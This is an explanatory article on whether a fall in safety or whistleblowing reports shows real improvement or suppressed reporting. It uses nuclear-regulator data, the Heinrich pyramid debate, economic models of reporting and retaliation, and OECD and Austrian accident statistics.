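# Severity mix and reporter diversity as tests of whether fewer safety reports mean fewer problems

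## Why a falling number of reports is ambiguous

Safety reporting systems collect accounts of errors, accidents and near misses from the people who see them happen. Hospitals, railways, airlines and nuclear plants use these systems to remove hazards before they do worse harm, and managers and regulators often treat the number of reports as a measure of how safe an organization is. But that number may fall because less is going wrong or because people have stopped reporting what goes wrong. Researchers and investigators have tried to tell which explanation is right by looking at how serious the reported events are, who files the reports, whether the reporters give their names, and how long they wait to report.

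The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil nuclear plants, accepts allegations from workers and the public, meaning claims of some impropriety or inadequacy in an activity it regulates. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2020* shows that the yearly number fell by more than half between 2016 and 2020. The agency's staff considered several possible causes. Six reactor plants had shut down and one construction project had stopped, but these closures were too few to account for the fall. The pandemic could not account for it either, since the decline began well before 2020. Few of the people who had filed an allegation complained about how the agency had handled it, so people did not seem to have lost faith in the programme. The staff concluded that the decline might suggest "more supportive environments for raising concerns", which was consistent with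 inspectors' observations at most sites.

The other reading is that workers had become afraid to report. The agency uses the term "chilling effect" when an event, decision or policy change leads people to believe that their employer discourages or suppresses safety concerns. Chilling-effect complaints were the second largest class of reactor concerns in 2020, although their number had dropped sharply since 2019. Workers most often alleged that managers dismissed concerns: nobody wrote the problem up, nobody acted on the write-up, or someone discouraged workers from writing one. Anonymous concerns also fell notably in 2019 and again in 2020. That drop fits both readings, because workers who feel safe have less need to hide their names, and workers who are frightened enough may not report at all.

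The agency's evidence that fewer reports mean fewer problems varies in strength. Complaints about how it handles allegations come only from people who filed an allegation, so they provide no information about those who kept silent. The inspectors' observations are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone filing an allegation, though the agency had fewer people on site in 2020.

These reports also went to a regulator, and a worker who cannot raise a problem with the employer may go to the agency instead. Fear of the employer can therefore raise the regulator's count while lowering the employer's own, so the agency's staff look more closely at any site that produces many allegations. They found that workers were not hesitant to raise concerns at the Vogtle construction site in Georgia, which drew many allegations in 2020. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual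 Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* records that staff confirmed a chilled environment in the operations department at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, which drew many in 2024. The national decline reversed in 2021, and the agency received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, but the rise is as hard to interpret as the earlier fall.

### Events, reports and reporting probability

Here, a report is a record that someone chooses to make of an error, an accident or a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The review *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace* found both a narrow definition in the literature, which covers only events, and a wider one that includes unsafe acts and hazardous conditions. An organization that switches from the narrow definition to the wider one will collect more reports even if nothing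 else changes.

The reporting probability is the chance that people who notice an event of a given kind will report it. Suppression is a fall in that probability caused by fear, pressure or incentives. Underreporting is broader and covers any unreported event, including those that staff forget, have no time to write up or do not recognize as reportable.

On average, then, the number of reports is a product:

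reports = events noticed × reporting probability

Suppose that staff at a plant notice 1,000 events in a year and report 40% of them, which gives 400 reports. The next year they file 200. They may have noticed 500 events and again reported 40%, noticed 1,000 and reported 20%, or noticed 1,250 and reported 16%. In the last case, the plant became more dangerous while its count halved. Even an accurate count cannot show which of these happened, because it depends on both the number of events noticed and the share reported. Counts from further years do not help, because both numbers can change every year. The number of events noticed can also fall without the plant becoming safer. If the plant cuts its inspections, staff notice fewer events and file fewer reports, even if they are as willing to report as before.

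The probability that an incident gets reported can vary greatly. *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System* cites earlier work by Healey and colleagues, in which the rate of reported patient falls at acute hospitals ranged from 0.2 to 11.5 per 1,000 bed days. Healey and colleagues attributed this more than fiftyfold difference mainly to the reporting habits of staff.

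### Outside checks and signs within the reports

An outside check measures problems without relying on anyone's choice to report, so it can be used to estimate the reporting probability. In the same hospital study, researchers searched a Japanese hospital's records for falls and found that 25% of them were missing from the incident reporting system. The reporting probability for falls in that hospital was therefore about 75%, or somewhat less if some falls appeared in neither the records nor the reporting system. Such checks take labour and work only for events that are recorded outside the reporting system. A fall usually gets into a patient's notes, but a near miss that only one person saw may not be recorded anywhere.

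Hence the interest in signs that an organization can read off the reports it already holds. Four of them recur.

- A rising share of serious reports. People can keep quiet about a near miss that nobody else saw, but a broken leg or a fire brings in doctors and supervisors, so fear should remove the minor reports first.
- Reports from fewer teams or roles. Fear often starts under one manager or in one trade, whose reports then dry up while the others continue.
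- Fewer anonymous reports. Those who withhold their names are likely to be the people with most to lose, and they may be the first to give up.
- Longer delays before reporting. A growing gap between an event and the report of it may mean that people are weighing the risk to themselves.

Each sign also has an innocent explanation. A safety campaign may have removed the minor hazards, a team may have closed, staff may trust management enough to sign their reports, or the events may have become harder to detect.

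The question matters especially at companies that develop AI systems. Employees train and test a model before anyone outside the company can use it, so they see most of its failures first, and outsiders have few records they can use to check whether a year with few reports also had few problems.

### The injury pyramid and the dispute over it

The argument from severity comes from an old idea in occupational safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, working from American insurance data, argued that serious accidents occur in a regular proportion to the many lesser ones. His figures were 300 incidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, which people usually draw as a triangle or pyramid. In the 1960s Frank Bird studied a far larger sample, which the Indian intensive-care guidelines *Quality indicators for ICU* put at 1,753,498 accidents. Bird's version has four layers, in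 the proportion 1 to 10 to 30 to 600. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, label the lower two layers near misses and unsafe acts, while others label them property damage and near misses.

If minor and serious events have the same causes, removing a cause should reduce both in proportion, which gives anyone judging a set of reports a pattern to check for. An organization whose minor injuries fall while its serious ones do not would need to explain the difference.

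*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) recounts that Heinrich's original data no longer exist in a form others can check, and that his severity classes were vague. Bracco and Ivaldi add that the reporting systems of the time made minor injuries and near misses hard to count. This matters for using the pyramid as a test, because a ratio built from reports depends partly on how likely events were to be reported. Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 may reflect what people told insurers as much as what happened to them.

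The proportions also vary between activities. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) compared outcomes in medication errors, emergency department visits and British road accidents, found marked variation, and rejected the fixed ratio. Studies by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, summarized in Open University teaching material, also found marked differences between types of organization.

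*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things* (2024) plots official figures for American construction from 2010 to 2021, when the rate of nonfatal injuries fell steeply while the rate of deaths levelled off. The paper argues that this divergence would be impossible across billions of hours of work if injuries and deaths occurred in a fixed ratio, as the safety pyramid assumes. The argument is strong if the injury figures are complete. But *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) points out that injury counts are prone to underreporting, especially where employers tie them to incentives. Suppressed reporting of minor injuries would produce the same pattern, so the national totals alone cannot show whether the pyramid is wrong or reports are missing.

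Evidence on causes is less affected by this difficulty. In *The Things That Hurt People*, safety experts examined construction cases without knowing how badly anyone had been hurt, looking for seven factors that might distinguish the serious ones. Two factors did: the lack of a safeguard aimed directly at the energy source, and a work plan that was missing or not followed. Near misses with the potential to kill did not differ from actual deaths and serious injuries on any of the seven. These results partly follow from the definitions, since the researchers counted a case as a potentially serious near miss only if it involved high energy and no direct safeguard, and included minor injuries only if the energy was low. The study therefore compared different hazards as much as different outcomes. The paper also describes a Dutch study, Bellamy (2015), that compared accidents within the same type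 of hazard. Every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in the nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. For example, ventilation failure was a factor in 36% of fatal explosion accidents and 13% of nonfatal ones.

Yorio and Moore tested the pyramid with records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, checking whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional incident without injury by 1.08, roughly the order Heinrich would have expected. But injuries that cost no working days predicted deaths better than injuries that did. Much of the pattern also reflected the size of the mine. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and the other classes of incident, the figure for disabling injuries fell to 1.37 and the two middle classes had no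 detectable effect. Whether they found a pyramid also depended on how they sorted injuries by severity. When they instead ranked mines by total days lost, a regular gradient appeared, and it remained after they adjusted for hours worked, except in the lowest band.

In the same study's raw totals, mines reported 99,643 injuries with lost or restricted days, 47,643 lesser injuries and only 22,140 incidents without injury, which inverts this part of the pyramid. Federal rules required mines to report only certain kinds of injury-free event, such as roof falls and fires that burned for more than half an hour. If such a rule changed, the ratio would change immediately, even if safety did not.

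A universal ratio of minor to serious events is therefore not credible, but the test for suppression requires only that the true ratio, even if unknown, stays the same for the same kind of work under the same recording rules, and that staff keep reporting the same share of serious events. Suppose a plant records 600 minor and 20 serious events in one year, a severity ratio of 30, and 300 minor and 20 serious events in the next, a ratio of 15. If the hazards had halved, the plant should have recorded about 10 serious events in the second year, and the ratio should have stayed near 30. If the work has not changed, the likelier explanation is that staff have become half as likely to report a minor event.

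Estimating how many reports are missing is harder, because it requires knowing the true ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) made such an estimate for British railway work, and judged three lost-time injuries per major injury reasonable for that type of work.

Even the more modest comparison between years can mislead. The severity ratio may change because the plant has taken on more dangerous work, or because it has fixed its slippery floors but not its cranes. It may also change by chance, because serious events are few. Bayona and colleagues note that injury rates need millions of working hours to become statistically stable, which takes most companies years. A site that averages four serious events a year can expect anything from one to eight by chance, so its severity ratio may double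 or halve without any change in hazards or willingness to report.

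## How suppression should change the mix of reports

The severity test assumes that frightened people stop reporting minor events before they stop reporting serious ones. Whether they do depends on what they stand to lose and gain by reporting. Economists have modelled this decision, and some of their models are also relevant to who reports, whether they give their names and how long they wait.

### A worker's choice after an accident

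*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) models a firm with two workers, one of whom has an accident and must decide whether to report it. The example is a nurse who strains her back while moving a patient. If she reports the injury, the hospital may give her a lifting device or a colleague's help, which makes another injury less likely. But the hospital also learns that she may be prone to accidents. If demand falls and it has to dismiss someone, it will dismiss her rather than a colleague with no accident on record. If she doesn't report the injury, the two are equally likely to be dismissed.

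A worker who reports therefore loses the job whenever the firm has to cut, and otherwise keeps it with a lower risk of another accident. A worker who stays silent loses the job in only half of such cases, but keeps the old risk. When only one of the two has had an accident, that worker reports it if

½δq + (1 − δ)(q − q′) > ½δ(w − b) / α

where

- δ is the chance that the firm will have to dismiss one of the two workers;
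- q is the chance that the worker will have another such accident if the firm changes nothing, which the worker knows after the accident and the firm does not;
- q′ is the same chance after the firm has paid for prevention;
- w is the wage and b the value of being unemployed, so that w − b is what a dismissed worker loses;
- α is the harm that an accident does to the worker, in the same units as the wage, and so measures severity.

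The left side is the accident risk the worker avoids by reporting. The right side is the extra income the worker can expect to lose by reporting, divided by the harm of an accident.

A larger α makes the right side smaller, so workers report serious accidents more often because preventing a repeat is worth more to them. A higher risk of dismissal discourages workers from reporting, but less for serious accidents than for minor ones.

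If prevention halves the risk of a repeat and a dismissed worker loses 40 units, the condition simplifies to q > 40δ/α. When the firm has a 10% chance of having to dismiss someone, workers report a minor accident (α = 10) if they think a repeat is more than 40% likely, and a serious one (α = 40) if they think a repeat is more than 10% likely. If the chance of dismissals doubles to 20%, these thresholds rise to 80% and 20%. Workers who put the risk of a repeat between 40% and 80% then stop reporting minor accidents, while only those who put it between 10% and 20% stop reporting serious ones.

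Among workers with equally severe accidents, those who think theirs was a fluke stop reporting first, so the first reports to disappear are the least useful for prevention. In the model, firms can even receive too many reports. When nobody fears dismissal, workers report accidents that are unlikely to recur, and firms spend more on preventing them than the accidents justify.

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, had reached a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, a worker who reports an injury receives compensation, which rises with severity, but also gains a reputation that makes dismissal more likely in later layoffs. The reputation does the same harm however severe the injury. Workers therefore report only accidents above a certain severity, and this cutoff rises when unemployment makes a lost job harder to replace. Boone and van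 Ours assume that fatal accidents always come to light, so they can serve as a reference category. This is a class of event so serious that people almost always report it, which lets analysts compare other reports against it. Labour statistics from 16 OECD countries and from Austrian factories fit the prediction that fear mainly removes the milder reports.

### Four scenarios

Suppose an organization's staff notice 1,000 minor events and 50 serious ones in a year, and report 40% of the minor events and 90% of the serious ones. That gives 445 reports, 10.1% of them about serious events. The table shows the reports the organization could expect the next year under four changes.

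| Scenario | Minor reports | Serious reports | All reports | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 45 | 445 | 10.1% |
| (a) All events halve | 200 | 22.5 | 222.5 | 10.1% |
| (b) Events stay the same, but staff report only 20% of minor and 85% of serious ones | 200 | 42.5 | 242.5 | 17.5% |
| (c) Minor events halve and nothing else changes | 200 | 45 | 245 | 18.4% |
| (d) Events stay the same, but staff report only 30% of minor and 20% of serious ones | 300 | 10 | 310 | 3.2% |

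Scenario (b) is the kind of suppression that Boone and colleagues predict, and the serious share of reports rises as expected. But it rises slightly more in (c), where the organization has become safer. The two sets of reports are almost identical, although staff noticed 1,050 events in (b) and 550 in (c). The number of serious reports doesn't distinguish them either, because a count of about 45 can easily vary by six or seven from year to year by chance. To find out which had happened, the organization would need an outside check on the minor events.

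In scenario (d), people have become most afraid to report the most serious events, and the figures look excellent because the organization receives fewer and milder reports. It would have received the same reports if staff had kept reporting as openly as before, but minor events had fallen by a quarter and serious events by more than three quarters.

The serious share of reports can therefore rise because of real improvement or fall because of suppression. A steady share doesn't prove safety either, because the organization would have received exactly the reports in (a) if events had stayed the same and staff had halved their reporting of both kinds.

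### When the gravest reports disappear first

Scenario (d) requires the expected harm to a worker from reporting to rise faster with severity than the benefit. Boone and colleagues rule this out by assuming that dismissal is equally harmful and equally likely after any accident. Suppose instead that, in the numerical example above, the chance of dismissal were 60% after a serious accident and still 10% after a minor one. Workers would then report a serious accident only if they thought a repeat more than 60% likely, compared with 40% for a minor one, so reports of serious accidents would disappear before reports of minor ones.

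The model also deals with people who report their own injuries. A nurse who strained her back will be hurt herself if the accident recurs, so she gains more from reporting a worse injury. Workers who report errors or other people's misconduct may risk more by reporting as the harm gets worse, without gaining more. For example, a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug will not be hurt if it happens again, but the worse the patient's injury, the more she may have to fear from admitting the mistake.

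There is some evidence that reporting more serious wrongdoing brings worse retaliation. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) used data from military and civilian employees of a large American base. According to a summary by INFORMS, which published the study, women who reported more serious wrongdoing faced more severe retaliation. Rank did not protect women, although power did help men. The study measured retaliation as employees perceived it.

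A wrongdoer may also deliberately make reporting riskier. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an authority, a person who may misbehave and a witness. The witness tells the authority whether the person misbehaved, and the authority decides whether to intervene, for instance by opening an investigation. The wrongdoer cannot see what the witness said but can see whether an investigation begins, and can threaten beforehand to punish the witness if one does.

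If an authority investigates every accusation, and never investigates without one, every investigation reveals that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then keep the witness silent by threatening a terrible punishment, and never has to carry it out because no investigation follows. If the authority sometimes investigates without an accusation, the witness can plausibly deny having talked. The wrongdoer must then sometimes punish a witness who kept quiet, which makes the threat less attractive to use.

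The wrongdoer gains from making the threat when

σ₁L > σ₀(L + K)

Here σ₁ is the chance that the authority intervenes after an accusation, and σ₀ is the chance that it intervenes without one. L is what the wrongdoer loses from an intervention, and K is what the wrongdoer loses by inflicting the smallest punishment that would silence the witness. If σ₀ is zero, the wrongdoer always gains by making the threat.

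Chassang and Padró i Miquel do not include severity in their model, but a wrongdoer usually has more to lose when the wrong is more serious. In one of their numerical examples, L is 10, and threatening the witness is worthwhile once the authority is about 9.7 times as likely to intervene after an accusation as without one. If L is 20 and everything else stays the same, the threat is worthwhile at a ratio of about 5.6. An authority with a ratio of 8 would then hear about the less serious wrong but not the more serious one. This is the pattern in scenario (d), though the model does not guarantee it. A more serious wrong may also make the witness more eager to speak, and the wrongdoer then needs to threaten a harsher punishment, which is more of a burden to carry out.

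In the original example, the authority does best by investigating half of all accusations and about 5% of the cases in which the witness reports nothing wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that a government may look suspicious if it leaves accusations uninvestigated. It can avoid this by investigating all of them, provided that it also investigates enough cases without an accusation.

They illustrate the point with what they call a suggestive anecdote. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of publicly owned companies, used to investigate only when it received a complaint, and between 1999 and 2004 it received about four a year. It then began to examine some companies every year regardless of complaints, and between 2005 and 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year. One explanation is that a company's auditor could now complain without an investigation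 exposing the auditor as the source. Other explanations are possible, but if this one is right, complaints rose more than tenfold without any change in the quality of the accounts.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single intervention policy, any rate of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, so a count of reports alone can't show how much wrongdoing there is. When the policy changes, complaints may fall while wrongdoing rises. In one of their examples, the complaint rate drops from 70% to 30% while the share of people who misbehave rises from zero to 30%, because all the early complaints were malicious accusations against honest people.

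An authority can learn more by doubling both σ₁ and σ₀. Their ratio stays the same, so an investigation is no stronger evidence than before that the witness talked. In the model, any change in the complaint rate must then come from a change in behaviour, and wrongdoing must have fallen by at least as many percentage points as the complaint rate rose or fell. An organization that only compares this year's reports with last year's cannot draw this conclusion, because it has not changed its policy in this way.

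### Reports from fewer teams

One way to measure the spread of reports over teams is the effective number of reporting teams:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the teams' shares of all reports. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If ten teams each file 10% of the reports, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one team files 60% and four others file 10% each, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 and the effective number is 2.5, although five teams still report.

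The number of teams that report can also fall by chance when there are fewer reports. Suppose ten teams file ten reports each, and 80 of the 100 reports then disappear at random. On average, about nine teams will still appear among the remaining 20. If the 20 are instead new reports, each equally likely to come from any team, the average is about 8.8. An organization that hears from only four or five teams after such a fall should therefore look for a cause other than chance. The effective number of teams drops further, to about 7, because some teams will happen to have four reports and others one. The effective number for a year with 20 reports should therefore be compared with 7 rather than 10.

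These calculations assume that each report arrives independently of the others, which is rarely quite true. One report may encourage a colleague to file another, and one reprimand may stop a whole shift from reporting. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) similarly treats victims' decisions as independent, given the probability of reporting, when examining how far a college's yearly count could move if only that probability varied and the number of assaults stayed the same. Extreme outliers may violate this assumption, according to the paper. When reports come in clusters, chance alone produces more concentration than the simple calculation predicts.

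The effective number is also poor at detecting suppression, the case that matters most. If one of ten equal teams stops reporting, the number only drops from 10 to 9. If fear reduces reporting evenly across the organization, the number hardly changes. It can even rise. If the team that filed 60% of the reports in the earlier example stops reporting, the other four each account for 25%, and the effective number goes up from 2.5 to 4. An organization would therefore do better to also compare each team's reporting with its own past. A team that used to file ten reports a year and now files none deserves attention regardless of the effective number.

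Reports can also become concentrated without suppression. Hazards may remain in one department after the others have removed theirs, or one team may have been trained in how to report.

Fear may also concentrate reporting among fewer members of a team. In Boone and van Ours's model, only a worker's first report harms their reputation, so workers who have reported once report every later accident, while those who have never reported keep quiet about the milder ones. If real workers behave this way, a growing share of reports will come from people who have reported before. An organization could detect this only by counting individual reporters, which it cannot do when reports are anonymous.

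### Withheld names

Fear can raise or lower the share of anonymous reports. The share will rise if people who are afraid to be named trust the channel to hide their identity and keep reporting without their names, and it will fall if they don't trust the channel and stop reporting.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose an organization receives 80 signed reports and 20 anonymous ones. Fear then spreads, and of the 80 people who used to sign, 20 stop reporting and 20 withhold their names. That leaves 40 who sign and 40 who would report anonymously. If 30 of those 40 distrust the channel and stop reporting too, the organization receives 40 signed and 10 anonymous reports. The total has halved, but the anonymous share is still 20%.

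People who fear retaliation often still report under their own names. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in several industries and found that only 13% had reported anonymously. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40% to 80% of the cases. The study covers only people who came forward, so it cannot show how many others would have reported if they had trusted an anonymous channel.

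Reporting anonymously can also leave a reporter worse off if their identity comes out. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. About 8% said they had experienced retaliation, and the risk may have been higher for those who reported anonymously and were later identified than for those who complained openly. An employee who expects to be identified may therefore prefer to sign the report or say nothing.

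A reporter's identity can leak even if nobody reveals the name. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an employee who reports a concern in confidence to an independent auditor, who soon afterwards inspects the employee's organization. The organization never sees the report, but it sees the inspection, and if only a few employees knew about the problem, it can guess who reported it. The same can happen inside a company, for example when a safety department inspects a single team after a confidential report.

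Like Chassang and Padró i Miquel, Richter and Kusner propose that the auditor choose whom to inspect partly at random. They measure the protection this gives by how well the organization can detect a report from the pattern of inspections. The organization's chance of correctly detecting a report must exceed its chance of a false alarm by no more than a set margin. A margin of 10 percentage points would improve its chance of guessing correctly by at most 5 points.

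This protection makes the auditor much worse at finding the organization with the most reports if the auditor uses the simplest method, which is to ignore the reports some of the time and draw a target by lot. With ten organizations and a margin of 10 points, the auditor would have to draw lots at least 89% of the time and would miss the organization with the most reports at least 80% of the time, hardly better than the 90% of a pure lottery. Richter and Kusner instead propose adding random noise to the running total of reports about each organization and inspecting the one with the highest noisy total. The noise hides the effect of a single report but not a large lead.

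Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations. The method requires an auditor whom everyone can trust with the reports, and it does not protect against leaked access logs or what colleagues already know. The guarantee covers each report separately, so for someone who files five reports, the margin grows from 10 points to as much as 50. The most active reporters therefore have the weakest protection.

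An organization can also add the noise when it collects the answers. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder consider surveys of employees who fear retaliation. Some surveys ask respondents to randomize their own answers, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. Chassang and Zehnder's theory predicts that this will not help, because a frightened respondent can still give the safe answer. Having the survey system itself change some "no" answers to "yes" should help. If the system changes 20% of the "no" answers and leaves every "yes" alone, and 28% of the recorded answers are "yes", then the share of respondents who actually answered "yes" is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%. The organization learns how common the problem is, but no single recorded "yes" proves that an employee complained.

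The share of reports made anonymously depends partly on what people have seen happen after earlier reports. If an inspection exposes one anonymous reporter, others may become too afraid to use the channel, and the anonymous share may fall.

### Waiting for others

A person who fears being the only one to report a problem may wait until someone else does. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model this for accusations of sexual misconduct, where there is often no hard evidence and a single accusation may not be enough for the authorities to act. In their model, a victim does not know whether the same person has harmed or will harm anyone else. Victims suffer for making an accusation, some more than others, and an accusation that remains the only one achieves nothing.

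Lee and Suen concentrate on an outcome in which the authorities make an arrest only after two accusations. Victims who would suffer little for accusing someone do so at once. The others come forward only if they learn of another accusation. Waiting spares them from suffering for an accusation that achieves nothing, but it also deprives other victims of encouragement. In one numerical example, a guilty person has a 30% chance of harming someone in each of two periods, and more than three quarters of the victims who know of no earlier accusation do not report at once. Some of them never report, because nobody else comes forward.

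Delay and silence therefore have the same cause in this model. The model also gives a reason to treat late accusations with more caution, though not to dismiss them. True victims have more reason than false accusers to speak at once, because they think it more likely that there are other victims to encourage. In the same example, two prompt accusations are about 25 times as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one, and one prompt accusation followed by a delayed one is about 20 times as likely.

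Lee and Suen point out that an accuser may have much less to lose after leaving the firm. A late report may therefore mean that the person was afraid to report while employed there. But a wave of departures could also lengthen reporting delays, even if employees were no more afraid than before.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds that severe punishment can make witnesses more dependent on each other. In its model, witnesses run a greater risk of retaliation when their accusation fails. If the penalty is severe and a judge convicts whenever the accused has probably committed some offence, no matter which, a conviction comes to require accusations from every witness. With two possible offences, each with its own witness, the offender then commits at most one. The witness to that offence can expect to be the only accuser, and so has less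 reason to speak.

Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, applies similar reasoning to Britain's National Health Service. After someone has reported a problem, each colleague forms a rough impression of how serious it is and decides whether to back the report. Management accepts the report if enough colleagues support it. Colleagues do so only if the problem seems more serious than a certain cutoff:

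cutoff = [k + φH + D × s/(1 − s)] / B

In this formula, k is the trouble of giving evidence, φH is the harm a witness can expect from scrutiny of their own conduct, and D is what a colleague gains by having stayed silent when management rejects a report. The variable s is the share of colleagues whose support management requires, and B measures how much the credit for supporting a justified report grows with its severity. If management requires the support of three quarters of the colleagues instead of half, s/(1 − s) rises from 1 to 3, so colleagues give three times as much weight to the danger of backing a report that management rejects.

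Someone who sees a problem will stay silent if colleagues seem unlikely to help. Colleagues are more likely to back a report of a serious problem, so milder reports should disappear first, as in Boone and colleagues' model. But when a whole department has been at fault, people who give evidence invite questions about their own part in it. This raises φH and therefore the cutoff, which may keep serious and widespread problems hidden. Because colleagues in this model all decide at the same time, it explains why people depend on one another but not how long they wait.

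Ercole also shows how a rising number of reports can mislead. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces the punishment they face if management rejects their report, so more of them come forward, but it does not make their colleagues more willing to give evidence. Reports may then increase without management accepting more of them. Ercole therefore recommends judging a policy by the number of reports that an investigation confirms.

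Longer delays lower recent counts even if people eventually report every event. Suppose that 40 events happen each month and people report each one a month later. At the end of December, the organization has reports of the 440 events from January to November. The next year, people become hesitant and the delay grows to three months, so at the end of December the organization has reports of only the 360 events from January to September. Events seem to have fallen by 18%, although just as many happened and people will eventually report them all.

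Counting reports by the date they arrive distorts the trend differently. The organization would receive 480 reports in the first year and 400 in the second, as the delay grew. If the delay then stayed at three months, the organization would receive 480 again in the third year. Neither the fall nor the recovery would reflect a change in safety.

A longer reporting delay is hard to see at first. Any report of a December event received by the end of December must have arrived within 31 days of the event, so the latest events always seem to have been reported promptly. An organization has to wait several months before it can fairly compare the delays for those events with the delays for earlier ones.

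Suppression can also shorten the average reporting delay. If half of the reporters take two days and the other half hesitate for 30, the average is 16 days. If the hesitant half then stop reporting, the average falls to two.

### The four signs compared

The table shows how each sign should move in the three situations, ignoring chance. Suppressing serious reports has little effect on the last three signs when an organization calculates them from all reports together, because serious reports are usually few.

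| Sign | Real improvement | Suppression of minor reports | Suppression of serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious share | Steady if all events fall together; rises if mainly minor events fall; falls if mainly serious events fall | Rises | Falls |
| Effective number of reporting teams | Steady if all teams improve; falls if hazards remain in only a few | Falls if a few teams come to dominate; steady if fear is general; rises if the team with most reports falls silent | Little change |
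| Anonymous share | Steady; falls if people also come to trust management enough to sign | Rises if people trust the channel; falls if they do not | Little change overall; among serious reports, rises or falls with trust in the channel |
| Reporting delay | Steady; grows if the remaining problems are harder to detect | Grows if people hesitate; shrinks if the hesitant give up | Little change overall; among serious reports, grows if witnesses wait for one another |

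## Experiments and natural experiments on which reports disappear

In theory, fear could make people withhold either their minor reports or their most serious ones first. To find out which, researchers need cases in which the risk of reporting changed but the events did not. Such cases are rare. A recession, for example, makes workers more afraid of losing their jobs, but it also changes how hard they work. Unions protect miners who report injuries, but they may also make mines safer. The cleanest evidence comes from a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which researchers randomly varied how risky it was to answer honestly. Unlike the studies of accidents, its results suggest that people are most likely to withhold the most serious reports.

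### Unemployment and accidents in 16 countries

Workplace accident rates tend to fall in recessions. Work may become safer, because people work shorter hours at a slower pace and employers hire fewer newcomers, who have more accidents than experienced staff. Or workers may hide their accidents because a lost job is harder to replace. Boone and van Ours tried to distinguish between these explanations using national figures from 16 OECD countries between 1975 and 2001. They reasoned that deaths, which can't be hidden, should fall along with other accidents if recessions make work safer, but stay the same if workers are only hiding accidents.

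They estimated the equation

ln(accident rate) = country effect + year effect + country trend + β × ln(unemployment rate)

The country effects control for lasting differences in how countries define an accident, the year effects for influences common to all countries, and the trends for gradual changes within each country. The coefficient β is the percentage change in the accident rate when the unemployment rate rises by 1% of its own value.

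β was −0.32 for nonfatal accidents and −0.03 for fatal ones, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If unemployment doubles, say from 5% to 10%, these estimates imply that nonfatal accidents fall by about 20% and deaths by about 2%. The margin of error for deaths runs from about −0.15 to +0.09, which is narrow enough to show that deaths did not fall as steeply as other accidents.

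Boone and van Ours then tested the rival explanation. They added employment growth to the equation, to capture the hiring of newcomers, and then average hours worked. Neither had a detectable effect on fatal or nonfatal accidents, and the coefficient on unemployment hardly changed. Deaths did rise when manufacturing and construction employed a larger share of the workforce, so the death rate does respond when work becomes more dangerous. This makes its lack of response to unemployment more informative.

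If workers hide accidents because they fear losing their income, they should hide fewer where unemployment benefits are generous. The coefficient was −0.15 in countries with high benefits and −0.31 in countries with low ones. A slower pace of work would not obviously produce this difference, but countries with generous benefits may also differ in other ways, such as how well they protect workers from dismissal.

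The comparison with deaths assumes that a slower pace of work would reduce fatal and nonfatal accidents alike, which the dispute over the injury pyramid gives reason to doubt. Haste may cause many sprains and cuts but few deaths, so a recession could make work safer without lowering the death rate. The figures for hours measure how long people worked, not how fast. In a second dataset, covering 10 European countries from 1994 to 2002, longer hours were associated with more nonfatal accidents, though the result was only marginally significant. Unemployment had about the same effect there as in the main data. Some of the fall in accidents during recessions may therefore be real, but hours and hiring do not seem to explain most of it.

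Differences in recording distort the severity mix here too. Around 1990, deaths made up 0.07% of recorded accidents in Finland and 2.4% in Ireland, which recorded very few nonfatal accidents. Even within one country, chance variation can hide the effect of unemployment on the mix. If unemployment doubled, deaths per nonfatal accident would rise by about 22%. But Finland had 74 workplace deaths in 1990, and that number can easily vary by eight or nine (about 12%) from year to year by chance.

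### Dismissals in Austrian factories

National figures cannot show whether workers are right to fear dismissal. Boone and colleagues examined this in Austria by linking accident insurance records to employment records. They followed 205,170 male manual workers aged 25 to 49 at 1,256 manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2006. The workers reported 64,080 accidents. The researchers classed the 3,908 that led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death as severe, and the other 60,172 as moderate. Workers missed an average of 12.5 days after a moderate accident and 72 after a severe one.

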